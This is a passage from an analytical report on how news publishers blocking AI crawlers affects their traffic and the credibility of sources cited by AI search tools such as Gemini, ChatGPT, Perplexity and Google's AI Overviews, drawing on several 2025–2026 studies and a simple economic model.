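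Google has since tested how much it would lose without European news by removing news sites from the results of 1% of its users in eight EU countries. Liu (2025), in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, reported no change in Google's advertising revenue and a 0.8% drop in use. Google was negotiating payments with publishers at the time, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts*, reports that several experts questioned the test's design, although an outside assessor later confirmed that Google had run it and calculated the results accurately.

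The result suggests that European publishers would have limited power over Google's search business even if they all acted together. It is weaker evidence about assistants. Google's explanation is that the searches it lost earned little or no advertising money, but a company that sells subscriptions to its assistant could lose customers if the assistant can't answer questions about the news.

A publisher's threat to opt out is strongest when little else has been published on a topic, such as a local scandal that only one newspaper has investigated. Even then, the newspaper may be unable to get an AI firm to pay. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that a major news company can tell an AI firm to pay or face a lawsuit, while an individual blogger or photographer can't.

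Because publishers are afraid to opt out first, they also look more satisfied with AI search than they are. Stuart Forrest, a former audience executive at Bauer Media, told Digiday that if hardly anyone used Google's opt-out, Google could present this as proof that publishers were happy.

### Thirty news sites before and after blocking

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and Berman studied 30 large sites that official industry codes class as newspaper publishers. The list includes the *New York Times* and *The Guardian*, but also CNN, ESPN, BuzzFeed and the games site IGN. Twenty-four of the 30 began disallowing AI crawlers in robots.txt, mostly in mid-to-late 2023. Because they started in different weeks, the researchers could compare sites that had begun disallowing crawlers with sites that had not yet done so.

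News traffic rises and falls for many reasons, so Zhao and Berman used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar sites that haven't blocked AI crawlers from the change at sites that have. In a hypothetical example, a newspaper's weekly visits fall from 100,000 to 90,000 after it blocks the crawlers, while visits to comparable open sites fall from 100,000 to 97,000. A slow news month probably explains the shared 3% fall, and the other seven percentage points are the estimated effect of blocking.

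The method assumes that traffic to the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had blocked. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether traffic moved in parallel before the blocking. Zhao and Berman found no significant difference over the 12 weeks before blocking, or over the 24 weeks before. They then estimated the change in the first six weeks after blocking, using three sources of traffic data that ended before May 2024. The table converts their results from logarithms to percentages.

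| Traffic data | What they count | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated total visits worldwide, possibly including some bots | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, with an attempt to filter out bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Desktop browsing by a panel of American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The three estimates are similar, but they are based on largely the same sites over the same weeks, so anything unusual about those weeks would affect all three.

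The Comscore figure matters most to a publisher because it counts only people, but it's also the least certain. When Zhao and Berman compared the blockers with a mix of other sites weighted to match the blockers' earlier traffic, the estimated fall in human visits shrank to 1.8%, with an interval from −11% to +8%. A simpler version of difference-in-differences gave 6.3%, with an interval that excluded zero. Human readership probably fell, but the estimated size of the fall depends on the method.

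The researchers tested several other explanations for the result. They gave sites random blocking dates, and in two of the three versions of this test, none of the 50 random draws produced a fall as large as the real one. A recent drop in traffic didn't predict which sites would block. Nineteen of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in robots.txt around the time they blocked, and the other five made only minor changes.

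These checks can't make up for the small number of sites available for comparison, which included only six that never blocked, plus those that hadn't blocked yet. The sample contains several sports sites, whose traffic rises when the American football season starts in September. If sports sites were overrepresented among those not blocking, the rise could make the blockers appear to lose readers.

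Zhao and Berman think the fall most likely happened because AI answers mentioned the blocking publishers less often, but the timing makes this hard to believe. Few news sites disallowed ChatGPT-User at the time, and the new robots.txt rules mostly restricted AI training, for example by blocking GPTBot. Such rules could keep a publisher's articles out of future models, but they would be unlikely to reduce its visits by 7% within six weeks.

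The fall in traffic may not last either. The estimates stayed negative over a longer period, but they were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Traffic may have recovered, or the data may have become too noisy to show a continuing loss.

Smaller sites showed no clear fall. In the Semrush data, the 50 largest news publishers lost an estimated 6.7%, those ranked 51 to 100 lost 3.4%, and those ranked 101 to 500 gained 1.7%. Only the top group's result came close to statistical significance. The interval for publishers ranked 101 to 500 runs from −9% to +14%, so it doesn't rule out a 7% fall. Well-known publishers may have more to lose because assistants are more likely to mention them, but these data can't show that smaller publishers can block without losing anything.

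### What has changed since 2024

The choice publishers face about opting out has changed since 2023, because they can now lose citations as well as a place in training data. AI answers also reach far more people now, which makes a citation more valuable if people click on it, but the newer experiments suggest that few do.

Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) ran a randomised experiment in January and February 2026, paying 1,065 American volunteers to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For one group, the extension left Google's results unchanged. For a second group, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. A third group had to use Google's AI Mode for every search, but so many people dropped out or found ways around it that the results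 for this group are only suggestive.

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on ordinary links to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't see it, a fall of 38%. Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8% in a later summary of their results. On the remaining searches, where the extension had nothing to delete, both groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the overviews caused the difference.

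The overviews didn't lead people to search more often, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits overall. The original figures imply that AI Overviews cut outbound clicks by roughly 15% across all searches, including those without an overview. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. People who clicked through from a page with an overview didn't stay longer on the site, and the group without overviews was just as satisfied with its searches.

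The total loss depends on what people search for. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in the spring of 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A site that explains how to boil an egg is therefore probably more exposed than one whose readers search for a celebrity's name.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a smaller loss for Wikipedia. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, before and after Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, when German-speaking countries didn't yet have them. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and, in a similar comparison, by 4.82% relative to French ones. An earlier version of the study estimated a fall of about 15%, which some papers still cite. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's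 traffic comes from the United States, so the new estimates include many readers who never saw an overview.

Neither study measures what a publisher loses by opting out. Agarwal and Sen compared search pages with and without an overview, but when a newspaper opts out, Google can still write the overview from other sites. The newspaper therefore regains few of the readers who stop at the overview. It also loses its share of the clicks on links inside overviews, which Agarwal and Sen found were only about 8% of clicks.

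The result could be different for an exclusive story. If no other site has the facts, Google may have too little material for an overview, and people would then have to click on the newspaper's link. This benefit would disappear as soon as other sites rewrote the story. Until then, opting out could help most with reporting that is hardest for an assistant to replace.

### A rule for who leaves first

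In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) expresses the publisher's opt-out decision as a formula. Each publisher has a quality q between 0 and 1, which reflects traits such as reliability, depth and originality. The variable e is the share of the value of a publisher's pages that AI search captures by answering users directly. At e = 0, search works as it used to, and at e = 1 nobody clicks through.

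Visits from ordinary search would earn the publisher r for each unit of quality, so if it stays open it earns r(1 − e)q. If it closes, it loses that income but earns w for each unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences. It also pays a cost k for opting out, which is the same for every publisher. It therefore stays open if:

r(1 − e)q ≥ wq − k

Moving the terms with q to one side gives q[w − r(1 − e)] ≤ k. As long as search pays at least as well as the alternatives, the part in brackets is zero or negative and every publisher stays open. Once it is positive, a publisher stays open only if its quality is no higher than k divided by the part in brackets. The highest-quality publishers opt out first because the gain from opting out grows with quality but the cost does not.

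Suppose r = 1, w = 0.6 and k = 0.1, and publishers are spread evenly across all levels of quality. The highest quality among publishers that are still open is then 0.1 / (e − 0.4), capped at 1.

| Share kept by AI search (e) | Highest quality still open | Average quality of open publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
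| 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

At e = 0.4, the alternatives already pay as well as search, but no publisher opts out until e = 0.5 because the gain doesn't yet cover the cost of opting out. Above 0.5, the number opting out rises quickly with e. At e = 0.7, a publisher of quality 0.9 would opt out because it would earn 0.44 closed and only 0.27 open. A publisher of quality 0.3 would stay open because it would earn 0.09 open and 0.08 closed.

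The result is sensitive to the value of k. With k = 0.3, which Peyronnet uses in his example, no publisher opts out until e reaches 0.7. With k = 0.1, two thirds of publishers have opted out by that point.

### The erosion threshold

Peyronnet also asks whether the open web could keep renewing itself. In his model, open publishers use part of their income to produce new pages, while existing pages lose value as they go out of date. When AI search keeps more of the value, publishers have less money for new pages. He also assumes publishers turn to material that dates faster, such as live data, because direct answers can't replace it as easily.

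Peyronnet's erosion threshold is the level of e at which new pages only just make up for the value that old ones lose. The open web shrinks to a smaller but stable size if e is below the threshold, and dwindles towards nothing if e is above it. Competition among AI companies pushes e towards the threshold, because a company that holds back bears the whole loss while its rivals share the benefit.

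In Peyronnet's example, the threshold is about 0.74. If k falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and his other values stay the same, the threshold drops to about 0.56, because many of the publishers that pay for good new pages leave earlier. With those values, the open web at e = 0.7 in the table above would eventually die out. The rates at which publishers produce new pages and old pages lose value are invented too, so we can't use these thresholds to judge how close the real web is to a threshold.

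### How well the model fits real publishers

The order in which publishers opt out seems to match the formula, since in the counts described earlier, outlets with high factual reporting blocked GPTBot far more often than those with a mixed or low record. But the formula doesn't explain why many reputable news sites were already refusing AI crawlers by January 2024, before AI Overviews launched and when AI search took very little of their traffic. They may have objected to the use of their work for training, or hoped for payment later, and the formula includes neither motive.

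The model also assumes that a publisher loses all its search visits when it opts out. That would be true of a newspaper that blocked Googlebot, but not of one that refused only OpenAI or used Google's new control. Income that a publisher earns whether or not it opts out doesn't affect the choice, as Peyronnet notes. That includes most subscription income, since a newspaper with a paywall has subscribers even if it lets AI crawlers in. The alternative income w should therefore include only what the publisher gains by refusing, which could be close to nothing for a newspaper with no prospect of a licence.

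Licence income may depend more on a publisher's size than on its quality. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), individual creators lack negotiating power and fall below the minimum size that AI companies will deal with. A careful local newspaper might never get an offer, while a large tabloid publisher does. If size determines who can earn money by opting out, some large publishers with poor standards will opt out and many small ones with good standards will stay. The average quality of open pages would then fall less than in the table.

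Peyronnet's result also depends on the cost of opting out being the same for every publisher. If the cost rose in proportion to quality, q would appear in every term and cancel out, so all publishers would leave at the same value of e and average quality wouldn't change. Editing robots.txt takes almost no effort for a publisher of any size. Some real costs are roughly fixed, such as the time needed to negotiate a licence, and these would deter small publishers most. But Zhao and Berman's estimates suggest that the loss of visits is greatest at the largest sites.

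The formula also leaves out publishers that want influence more than income. A propaganda site with government funding benefits when an assistant repeats its claims, even if nobody visits the site. If that benefit is worth b, the site stays open whenever r(1 − e)q + b ≥ wq − k. With a large enough b, it stays open even at e = 1. The low rate of opt-outs among misinformation sites is consistent with this motive, but those sites may instead have few subscribers and no licence offers, and their robots.txt files would look the same in both cases.

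Sites that mass-produce pages to sell advertising have little reason to opt out, because they have nothing else to sell. But they need visitors, and if AI answers take enough of their clicks, some will close, which would raise the average quality of the remaining sites.

Good sources also stay open when they want to reach people. An agriculture ministry publishes its egg bulletin so that people will read it, and it loses no revenue when an assistant passes the figures on. Under the model, the ministry would be among the high-quality publishers that opt out first, but it has almost no reason to opt out.

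## Comparing the sources assistants cite with and without publishers that opt out

Suppose an assistant has 100 candidate pages for a question, 90 from reputable sites and 10 from poor ones. In May 2025, about 45% of reputable news sites and 3% of misinformation sites disallowed ChatGPT-User. If these sites opted out at those rates, about 50 reputable pages and nearly all of the poor ones would remain, and the share from poor sites would rise from 10% to about 16%.

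How much the share of poor pages rises depends on the starting mix. Opt-outs at these rates multiply the ratio of poor pages to reputable ones by 0.97/0.55, or about 1.76. If half of the candidate pages were poor, their share would rise to 64%, but if only 1% were poor, it would stay below 2%.

### Where the harm should gather

An assistant may need only one reliable page to get an egg price right, so for a single question it matters most whether any good source is left. If each of n good sources opts out independently with probability 0.45, the chance that all of them opt out is 0.45ⁿ.

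| Good sources on the question | None left, independent opt-outs | None left, opt-outs clustered by subject | None left, one owner decides for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5% | 45% |

Suppose 100 questions have one good source each and 900 have ten. If each source independently had about a 45% chance of opting out, the assistant would lose every good source for about 45 of the 100 single-source questions and probably for none of the 900. The harm should therefore fall mostly on data voids, the topics with few good sources, and a test that uses only the day's biggest stories could miss nearly all of it.

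Publishers don't decide independently, though. News Corp can opt out a dozen newspapers with one decision, and publishers that cover the same subject often have similar reasons to opt out. In the clustered column, we assume that 80% of publishers opt out in half of all subjects and 10% in the other half. The average is still 45%, so the overall mix of pages barely changes, but the chance of losing every source for a question with ten good ones is more than 150 times as high. Syndication has the opposite effect, because copies of an article on other sites give the assistant more chances to find the same facts.

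*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions for testing models, excludes every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had restricted AI use through Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's controls. This cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855, a loss of 30.4%. The exclusion was made partly because some questions were so niche that very few websites might have the answer. The 30.4% is only a rough guide to the share of questions that opt-outs would leave without a source, because some of those publishers may have refused only training, and other pages may have had the answer.

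Ranking can shrink or enlarge the effect of opt-outs. If 50 reputable pages are still open, a ranker that recognises quality could fill an answer's eight or so citations without using a poor page. It cannot do this when the only good page has opted out. Opt-outs may also remove the pages that would have ranked first, since large newspapers are among the most likely to refuse. The quality of the cited sources would then fall by more than the average quality of the pool suggests.

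ChatGPT's ranking only partly protects its answers from poor sources. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that a cited page ranked above an uncited one about 56% of the time with one model and 62% with a newer one, compared with 50% by chance. The two models still cited 24% and 19% of the pages retrieved below fifteenth place, so a poor page that moves up from fortieth to twentieth because publishers have opted out could well be cited.

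### Three Google products, one set of questions

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Google's own products. Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini can all draw on Google's index, but only Gemini has to leave out sites that block Google-Extended. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries on all three on 7 and 8 December 2025. The queries included real searches, shopping questions, debate topics and explanation requests from Reddit. They accessed Gemini 2.5 Flash through its API with search turned on, and compared sources for the 7,439 queries where all three products gave some.

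Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that Search and AI Overviews had each retrieved for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended. They include the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN, Reuters and NPR, as well as *Nature*, Wiley and ScienceDirect, so Gemini users can't count on those journal publishers to replace the missing news sources. Gemini is very unlikely to have missed all 21 by chance, which is strong evidence that Google honours the opt-out.

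Gemini also did not cite Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yelp or Tripadvisor, all of which block Google-Extended. Excluding them doesn't obviously make its sources worse. Hours before a boxing match, an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner, and the only cited source that said so was a satirical account's Facebook post, which Gemini could not have cited directly.

To compare credibility, Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. They then looked up the cited sites' Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

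| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| May use sites that block Google-Extended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sources of medium or low credibility, political queries | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |
| Sources of low credibility only, political queries | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| All sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-listed source from the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

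The rise from 10.6% to 15.0% is close to the arithmetic's rise from 10% to 16% mostly by coincidence. Nearly all of the extra sources have medium credibility, while the 3% opt-out rate in the arithmetic comes from misinformation sites. Low-credibility sources stayed below 1% in all three products.

MBFC had rated only about half of the sources, and the percentages don't capture swaps between two unrated sites. It may not cover some of the sites involved. Both AI products cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than Search did, and Gemini relied more on Fandom, a host of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. The political questions also all have the same form, and members of Congress usually have official biographies, so these questions provide little evidence about subjects with sparse coverage.

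### What AI Overviews reveal about access

Opt-outs don't appear to cause all of the difference between Gemini and Search, because AI Overviews, which Google-Extended doesn't restrict, also differ somewhat from Search. Grossman and colleagues estimated how likely each product was to cite a given site for a given query, allowing for the site's popularity and subject. AI Overviews, like Gemini, were significantly less likely than Search to cite sites that block Google-Extended.

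Subtracting the gap between AI Overviews and Search from the gap between Gemini and Search gives one estimate of how much access explains. On political queries, Gemini's share of questionable sources is 4.4 points higher than Search's and AI Overviews' share is 0.8 points higher, which leaves 3.6 points for access. For popular sites, the estimate depends on whether all sources are counted or only the first one listed. Across all sources, Gemini's shortfall is 9.9 points and AI Overviews' is 1.3, so access would explain 8.6 points, or most of Gemini's shortfall. For the first source listed, the shortfalls are 20.1 and 12.7 points, so access would explain 7.4 points, or little more than a third.

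The subtraction works only if Gemini and AI Overviews would choose similar sources given the same pages, which is doubtful. On average, only 11% of the sources that either one cited for a query appeared in both lists, the lowest overlap of any pair. Random variation explains only part of this, because two runs of the same query on Gemini had an overlap of 46%. The 3.6 points could therefore be partly due to differences in how the two products search and rank.

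One rival explanation for the gap is that AI assistants tend to cite less popular sites anyway. TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes* describes a study from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in which AI Overviews, Gemini and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o frequently relied on such sites. Google-Extended doesn't affect GPT-4o, so that opt-out alone can't explain the pattern. But many publishers that refuse Google also refuse OpenAI, and Grossman and colleagues had already accounted for popularity, at least in broad bands. The tendency to cite less popular sites therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

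AI Overviews also cite Google's own sites, especially YouTube, more than Search does. These extra citations replace citations to other sites, but it isn't clear why those would mainly be sites that block Google-Extended. The fall in government and educational sources also points to a change in how sources are selected, since most universities' public pages were open to AI crawlers in the counts described earlier.

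Two other explanations involve refusal less directly. First, a publisher that blocks Google-Extended may also have put nosnippet tags on its pages, which do keep their text out of AI Overviews. The gap would then be an access effect, caused by a control the researchers didn't record. Google's Search Console setting can't be responsible, because it didn't exist in December 2025. Second, refusing training may make a site less visible, as Google warned the CMA could happen with fine-tuning. Nobody has tested whether this happens with Google-Extended.

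AI Overviews still cite some of these publishers. On the political queries, they cited the *New York Times* more often than Search did. In the larger sample that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026, *USA Today*, another of the 21, was the fifth most cited site in AI Overviews. These cases make a better argument for access than the averages do, because they show that AI Overviews cite newspapers that Gemini can't.

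A news article from NJIT, the New Jersey university where most of the team work, doesn't distinguish between Gemini and AI Overviews. It reports that AI summaries withhold information from better sources "that restrict Gemini training bots". That description fits Gemini but not AI Overviews, where the restriction didn't exclude the pages and Google's system selected others.

### Disagreement over AI Overviews and ordinary search

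Studies disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better or worse sources than the search results below them. Xu and colleagues scored sites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the same first page of results.

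Much of that advantage comes from social media. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms supplied 49.9% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews. The advantage also disappears near the top of the page, where people look first.

| Links compared with the AI Overview | AI Overview's average score | Links' average score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
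| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI Overview's score changes slightly from row to row because each comparison covers only queries where both sides have at least one scored link. Scores were available for 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links.

About 30% of the sites in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of Google's results. These sites scored slightly higher than the ones that did appear (0.757 against 0.724) and included far fewer social media pages, so a source from beyond the first page isn't necessarily a poor one.

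In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) analyzed 2.8 million results collected in 2024 and 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones than ordinary search did. AI Overviews also cited the thousand most visited sites more often, whereas Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited popular sites less.

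The choice of rating probably doesn't explain why Xu and colleagues' results differ from Aral and colleagues'. Aral and colleagues used MBFC ratings, and AI Overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues switched to MBFC's scores for factual reporting. A third measure, based on which news sites link to each other, showed no clear difference.

The difference in queries is a more likely cause. Aral and colleagues reused fixed collections of queries that included shopping searches and questions about Covid. Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending in the United States, half of which were about sport. Google also changed the product between the two studies.

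These differences don't measure the effect of opt-outs, because AI Overviews and ordinary search had nearly the same pages available when the researchers collected their results. They are still a useful point of comparison. In Xu and colleagues' data, the AI Overview's lead over ordinary results ranges from −0.037 to +0.110 depending on how much of the page the comparison includes, with no change in access. A small drop in quality after many publishers opt out would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in Google's ranking.

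### The BBC, the Guardian and the effect of a licence

Two large, trusted British news outlets treat AI companies differently: the BBC blocks the crawlers of OpenAI, Perplexity and others, while *The Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI. In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. The figures in the table come from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026).

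| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers citing the BBC | 0% | 0% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Could the BBC refuse without leaving Search? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most cited news source | *The Guardian* (58% of answers) | *The Guardian* (53%) | BBC | BBC |

The BBC is absent from Gemini's sources but is the top source in AI Overviews, although Google owns both. Access is by far the simplest explanation. OpenAI confirmed it for ChatGPT, telling City AM that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. It said that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements so that those crawlers respect the file too (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*).

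IPPR's headline for the results was that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. ChatGPT never cited the BBC, so the same is true of any outlet it cited even once. GB News appeared in only 3% of its answers. After *The Guardian*, ChatGPT's main news sources were Reuters, *The Independent* and the *Financial Times*, so readers mostly got other established newsrooms in place of the BBC. This result is expected from the arithmetic, because many good outlets cover national news.

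*The Guardian* appeared nearly as often in Gemini as in ChatGPT, although its licensing deal with OpenAI doesn't cover Gemini. Its share of news links was higher in Gemini, at 37% against 27% in ChatGPT, according to Tobitt. The licence may therefore not explain its prominence in ChatGPT. The newspaper is large, free to read and, as of 2025, open to search crawlers, and those traits could explain its prominence in both assistants.

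The sample is small, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries. IPPR warns that the sources these tools cite can change overnight.

A German study gives more support for a licence effect. The Decoder reports that researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers over five weeks. Two sites owned by Axel Springer, which licenses its journalism to OpenAI, supplied about 13% of the references in ChatGPT's web version and 2% in answers through the API. The web version cited journalism more in general, but Springer's share was more than six times as high there as through the API, while public broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high (34.6% compared with 12.2%).

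So the licence may matter, but OpenAI hasn't explained why the two versions differ. One of the licensed sites is *Bild*, a tabloid that someone rating sites for quality wouldn't necessarily pick. Because the versions differ, researchers who test assistants through their APIs, as Grossman and colleagues did with Gemini, may be measuring a different set of sources from the one people see in the app.

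The effects of licensing and crawler access are also hard to separate, because some news sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined refuse every popular AI crawler except their licensing partner's. If the partner's assistant cites such a site often, the cause could be special treatment or simply the crawler's access. A fair test would compare the site, before and after the deal begins, with unlicensed sites of similar size and quality that also allow the partner's crawler.

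*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that also involved the BBC. In February 2026, the researchers asked six models 2,100 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash had written from same-day BBC reports in six languages. The models drew on quite different sources for the same events. The researchers caution that the test favours models whose makers have more permissive crawling arrangements with the BBC.

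Assistants can also fail to cite good sources whose publishers haven't opted out. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues interpret this as an English-language bias in retrieval, which would reduce citations to Hindi outlets just as an opt-out by those outlets would.

Even when many good outlets are open, an assistant may use only a few of them. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, used IPPR's data to calculate a standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. All four tools scored far higher than any route to online news in 2017, including search, social media and direct visits. The comparison is loose because the older data tracked what people read, while IPPR's links came from queries that an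 AI model wrote. If one newspaper supplies a third of an assistant's news citations, its opt-out will change a lot of answers, even if many other outlets remain available.

### Following publishers as they leave

The studies above mostly compare products at one point in time. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) tracked 8,082 news and media sites monthly from January 2022 to December 2025. They combined archived robots.txt files, MBFC ratings, and the analytics company Semrush's estimates of visits to each site from five assistants and from ordinary search. They excluded blocks on crawlers that only collect training data, so their count of opt-outs is more relevant to citations than most.

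The first comparison uses the average factual quality of the sites still open to each assistant, with each site given a fixed weight based on its search traffic in 2022. Because the weights are fixed, any change in the average comes from publishers leaving and not from the assistant's ranking. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the average fell as publishers left, as expected. For Gemini, it hardly changed, even though more sites had blocked Gemini than any other assistant (2,871 by the end of 2025). Predicting the loss of quality evidently requires knowing which sites opted out and how large they are, not just how many there are.

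Zhou and colleagues then examined visits to publishers' sites, focusing on those from Perplexity, which had the longest record. They compared 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity at some point with 5,427 that never did. The two groups' referrals from Perplexity had moved together before the blocks, but afterwards the blocking sites lost 46% to 48% of theirs. This is good evidence that opting out reduces a publisher's presence in Perplexity but doesn't eliminate it, in line with the BBC's 36%.

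The evidence is weaker for Zhou and colleagues' next conclusion, that the displaced visits went mainly to large sites and to sites with high factual quality. They estimate that when sites with 10% of the traffic in a size group block Perplexity, a site of similar size that stays open gets about 52% more referrals. Displaced visits can't plausibly explain an increase that large. If Perplexity's referrals were spread like search traffic, the remaining sites would gain only about 11%, even if the blocking sites lost every visit. The corresponding estimate for factual quality, 17%, is also too high for displaced visits to explain.

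Perplexity's own growth is a likely explanation for the apparent redistribution. The method removes growth that all sites share, but if referrals to large sites grew faster than referrals to small ones, and large sites also blocked more often, the difference in growth would look like redistribution. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with sites' ratings and sizes shuffled at random and found no effect on average. But shuffling would also erase any link between size and growth, so this test doesn't rule out the explanation.

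The mix of sites that Perplexity actually sent people to is a simpler and more convincing measurement. It became only slightly less factual over the period, although the pool of open sites had worsened. On a scale where 0 is best and 10 is worst, Perplexity's referrals averaged 1.68 in 2025, well below the 2.50 average for ordinary search. All five assistants scored better than search, with Grok last at 2.18.

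Assistants sent visitors to different kinds of sources than search did. Newspapers received 23.6% of search visits to the sites in the sample, but 6% to 13% of visits from assistants. Academic journals received 1.7% of visits from search and 10% to 16% from assistants. Charities, foundations and similar organisations also received a much larger share from assistants than from search. Some of this difference may reflect what people ask assistants about, but it suggests that a journal can take an absent newspaper's place as easily as an unreliable source can.

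Visits are an imperfect measure of citations, because people choose which links to click and may prefer names they trust. If an answer cites one respected newspaper and five poor sites, all its visits could go to the newspaper, and these figures would overstate the quality of its sources. The sample also includes only sites that MBFC has rated, so a new content farm could replace a newspaper in citations without appearing in the data.

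### A design that would settle cause

A researcher testing whether opt-outs push assistants toward worse sources needs to ask an assistant the same questions before and after it loses access to a publisher's pages, and compare the results with those from an assistant that keeps its access. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* shows how to date the change using the HTTP Archive's stored copies of robots.txt files. That study measured publishers' traffic, but the same approach would work for measuring the quality of cited sources.

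Suppose a group of newspapers blocks OpenAI's search crawler but not Anthropic's, and a researcher has already collected several hundred questions that the newspapers can answer, sorted by how many other good sources exist. The share of citations that go to poor sources might then look like this, using invented figures.

| Questions | Assistant that lost access | Assistant that kept access | Estimated effect |
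|---|---|---|---|
| One or two good sources | 20% → 34% | 20% → 22% | +12 points |
| Ten or more good sources | 10% → 12% | 10% → 11% | +1 point |

This comparison also uses the difference-in-differences method, and the assistant that kept access shows what would have happened without the opt-outs. Sorting the questions by coverage in advance tests the prediction that harm is concentrated where coverage is thin, a pattern that an average over all questions would hide.

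The researcher has to run each question many times on each date. Source lists from two runs of the same query overlapped by 66% in AI Overviews and 46% in Gemini, so comparing one run before an opt-out with one run after it would mostly measure noise. The researcher should also open every cited page and have it rated by people who don't know which assistant cited it or when. Ratings of whole sites leave out about half of the sources and miss good articles copied to obscure sites. Since one owner can make the same opt-out decision for 20 newspapers, the analysis should treat those newspapers as one case.

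The hardest problem is that publishers choose when to opt out. A newspaper might do so just as it starts a major investigation or as a licence deal falls through, and either event could itself affect its citations. Changes that publishers don't schedule allow a much better comparison, and two of those described earlier are due in early 2027. Copilot should regain some pages when Microsoft's old page tags expire on 1 March. Publishers that use the shared training signal only to refuse training will drop out of Gemini's answers when Google adopts it. Both comparisons need baseline data collected before the change.

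Once Google's page-level controls arrive, a newspaper could go further by randomly withholding half of its new articles from AI Overviews and recording what Google cites in their place. Random selection would rule out timing as an explanation for differences in what Google cites, though the newspaper might be reluctant to withhold its exclusives, which would be the most informative articles to test.

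The companies that make AI assistants could run the cleanest version of this comparison, much as Google did when it removed European news from some users' search results. They could have an assistant answer the same questions with and without a set of newspapers that still allow access and resemble those that have opted out, then have raters compare the sources. Outsiders could run the same test through any search API that lets developers exclude named sites. The test would measure the immediate effect of losing access, but not what happens later if other sites start writing pages to replace the missing coverage.

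## Whether spam and planted pages fill the gaps

An assistant that can't use a newspaper's report will usually cite another page, which may be just as good. If the newspaper in the egg example had opted out, any of these pages could take its place.

| Replacement | How well it would answer the egg question |
|---|---|
| Another reputable outlet | Usually as well, unless the missing report was exclusive |
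| An encyclopedia | Good on how bird flu affects supply, but probably out of date on this week's price |
| A syndicated copy | Just as well, if the copy is complete and current |
| A forum | First-hand prices from a few shops, with guesses about the cause |
| A commercial page | An egg producer knows its own prices but has an interest in how it explains them |
| Machine-written spam | May repeat a correct price from elsewhere, or give an old or invented one |
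| State propaganda | May get the price right and blame a foreign enemy for it |

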